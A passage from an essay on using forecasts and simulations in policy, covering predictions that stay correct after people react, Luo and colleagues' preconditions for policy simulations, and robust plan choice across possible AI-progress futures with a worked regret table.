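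They see some promise in language-model agents, which can argue about a norm or reinterpret it, even though these agents are opaque and can recognise textbook findings. But improving the agents' conversation doesn't add courts, inherited wealth or a police force to a simulated town.

The argument is convincing against anyone looking for permanent laws of society. It is less of a problem for forecasters, who need only a pattern that lasts until the forecast comes due. They can sometimes allow for the reaction as well. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public prediction can remain correct even if people respond to it. Suppose that a serious accident has a 50 per cent chance if nobody expects it, and that publishing a probability *f* makes people more careful, so that the actual probability becomes

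0.5 - 0.4*f*

Publishing a forecast of 50 per cent would make the actual probability 30 per cent. But a published forecast of 36 per cent would be right, because the reaction to it would bring the actual probability to about 36 per cent.

A public forecast can remain correct after people react to it if their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast. But suppose a government ignores any forecast below 20 per cent, and otherwise takes action that cuts the risk from 50 to 5 per cent. No public forecast can then be right, because publishing 50 per cent lowers the risk to 5 per cent, while publishing 5 per cent leaves it at 50. The forecaster could still correctly say that the risk is 5 per cent if the government acts and 50 per cent if it doesn't, which would be more useful to the government than either number alone.

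### Simulations in the policy record

If a simulation forecasts what will happen if a government acts and what will happen if it doesn't, the government can check only one of those forecasts, because it either acts or doesn't. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) say in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that this prevents anyone from validating a policy simulation by ordinary measures of accuracy. If a city adopts a housing policy because it did best in a simulation, nobody will see how the rejected policies would have done.

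They also worry about what happens to a result after officials accept it. An agency may publish a simulated estimate with many warnings, and later modellers may use it as the baseline for their own work. If the warnings disappear along the way, agreement between the old and new simulations may look like confirmation. A simulation can also be harmful because it is accurate. One that helps a government design services for immigrants could help another government find the most effective way to deport them.

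Luo and colleagues want governments to meet three conditions before they rely on simulated populations:

- They shouldn't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, because the historical data may reflect discrimination.
- The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, and be able to challenge the interpretation.
- The official record should name who made each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation shouldn't control its validation.

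The third condition is the easiest to apply to simulations of future AI. A company that simulates how its agents would behave in a market has an interest in the result, so outsiders should be able to see which runs it left out. The second condition is harder to apply to a society that doesn't exist, although people who would have to live under a proposed rule can still take part. But Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any disagreement between a simulation and a community's own account as a failure of the model. People sometimes mispredict what they will do, so researchers should investigate both the simulation and the account when they disagree.

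### Choosing a plan without agreeing on the odds

People who disagree about how much weight to give each possible future may still agree on a plan. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND proposed testing plans across very many simulated futures. The modeller looks for futures in which a plan fails, changes the plan, and tests it again. The aim is a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is rarely the best.

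Suppose a government is choosing between three plans for the futures that the two forecasters simulated: impose emergency rules now, wait, or build up its ability to test AI systems. The table shows how good each plan's result would be in each future, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows how many points, at most, each plan could score below the best plan for the future that occurs.

| | Speeds up | Steady | Stalls | Largest loss |
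|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Build up testing | 6 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Testing is not the best plan in any single scenario, but it is never more than 2 points worse than the best. With the first forecaster's weights, it has the highest average, at 5.7 points. With the second's, waiting has the highest average, but by only 0.1 points. Both forecasters can therefore accept testing, although one thinks the programmers are more than twice as likely to lose their jobs as the other does.

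Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach. They think that whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, governments should invest in technical staff, independent testing and ways of tracking progress. Strict safety requirements that take effect at once make sense mainly if it arrives early, and waiting to help displaced workers makes sense mainly if it arrives late. They also suggest signs that should make officials reconsider, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research.

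This approach still depends partly on probability, because someone has to decide which futures to include. If officials add one in which companies use good test results to justify releasing a dangerous system, testing might score 0 there and no longer look safe. If they include every disaster anyone can imagine, no plan will look safe, so they need at least a rough judgement of which futures are too improbable to matter.

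The scores may also be wrong. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. Testing should then score much less than 6 points in the fastest future. If it scored only 1, its largest loss would rise from 2 to 7, and the government would have little reason to call it the safe choice unless it could build up testing faster.
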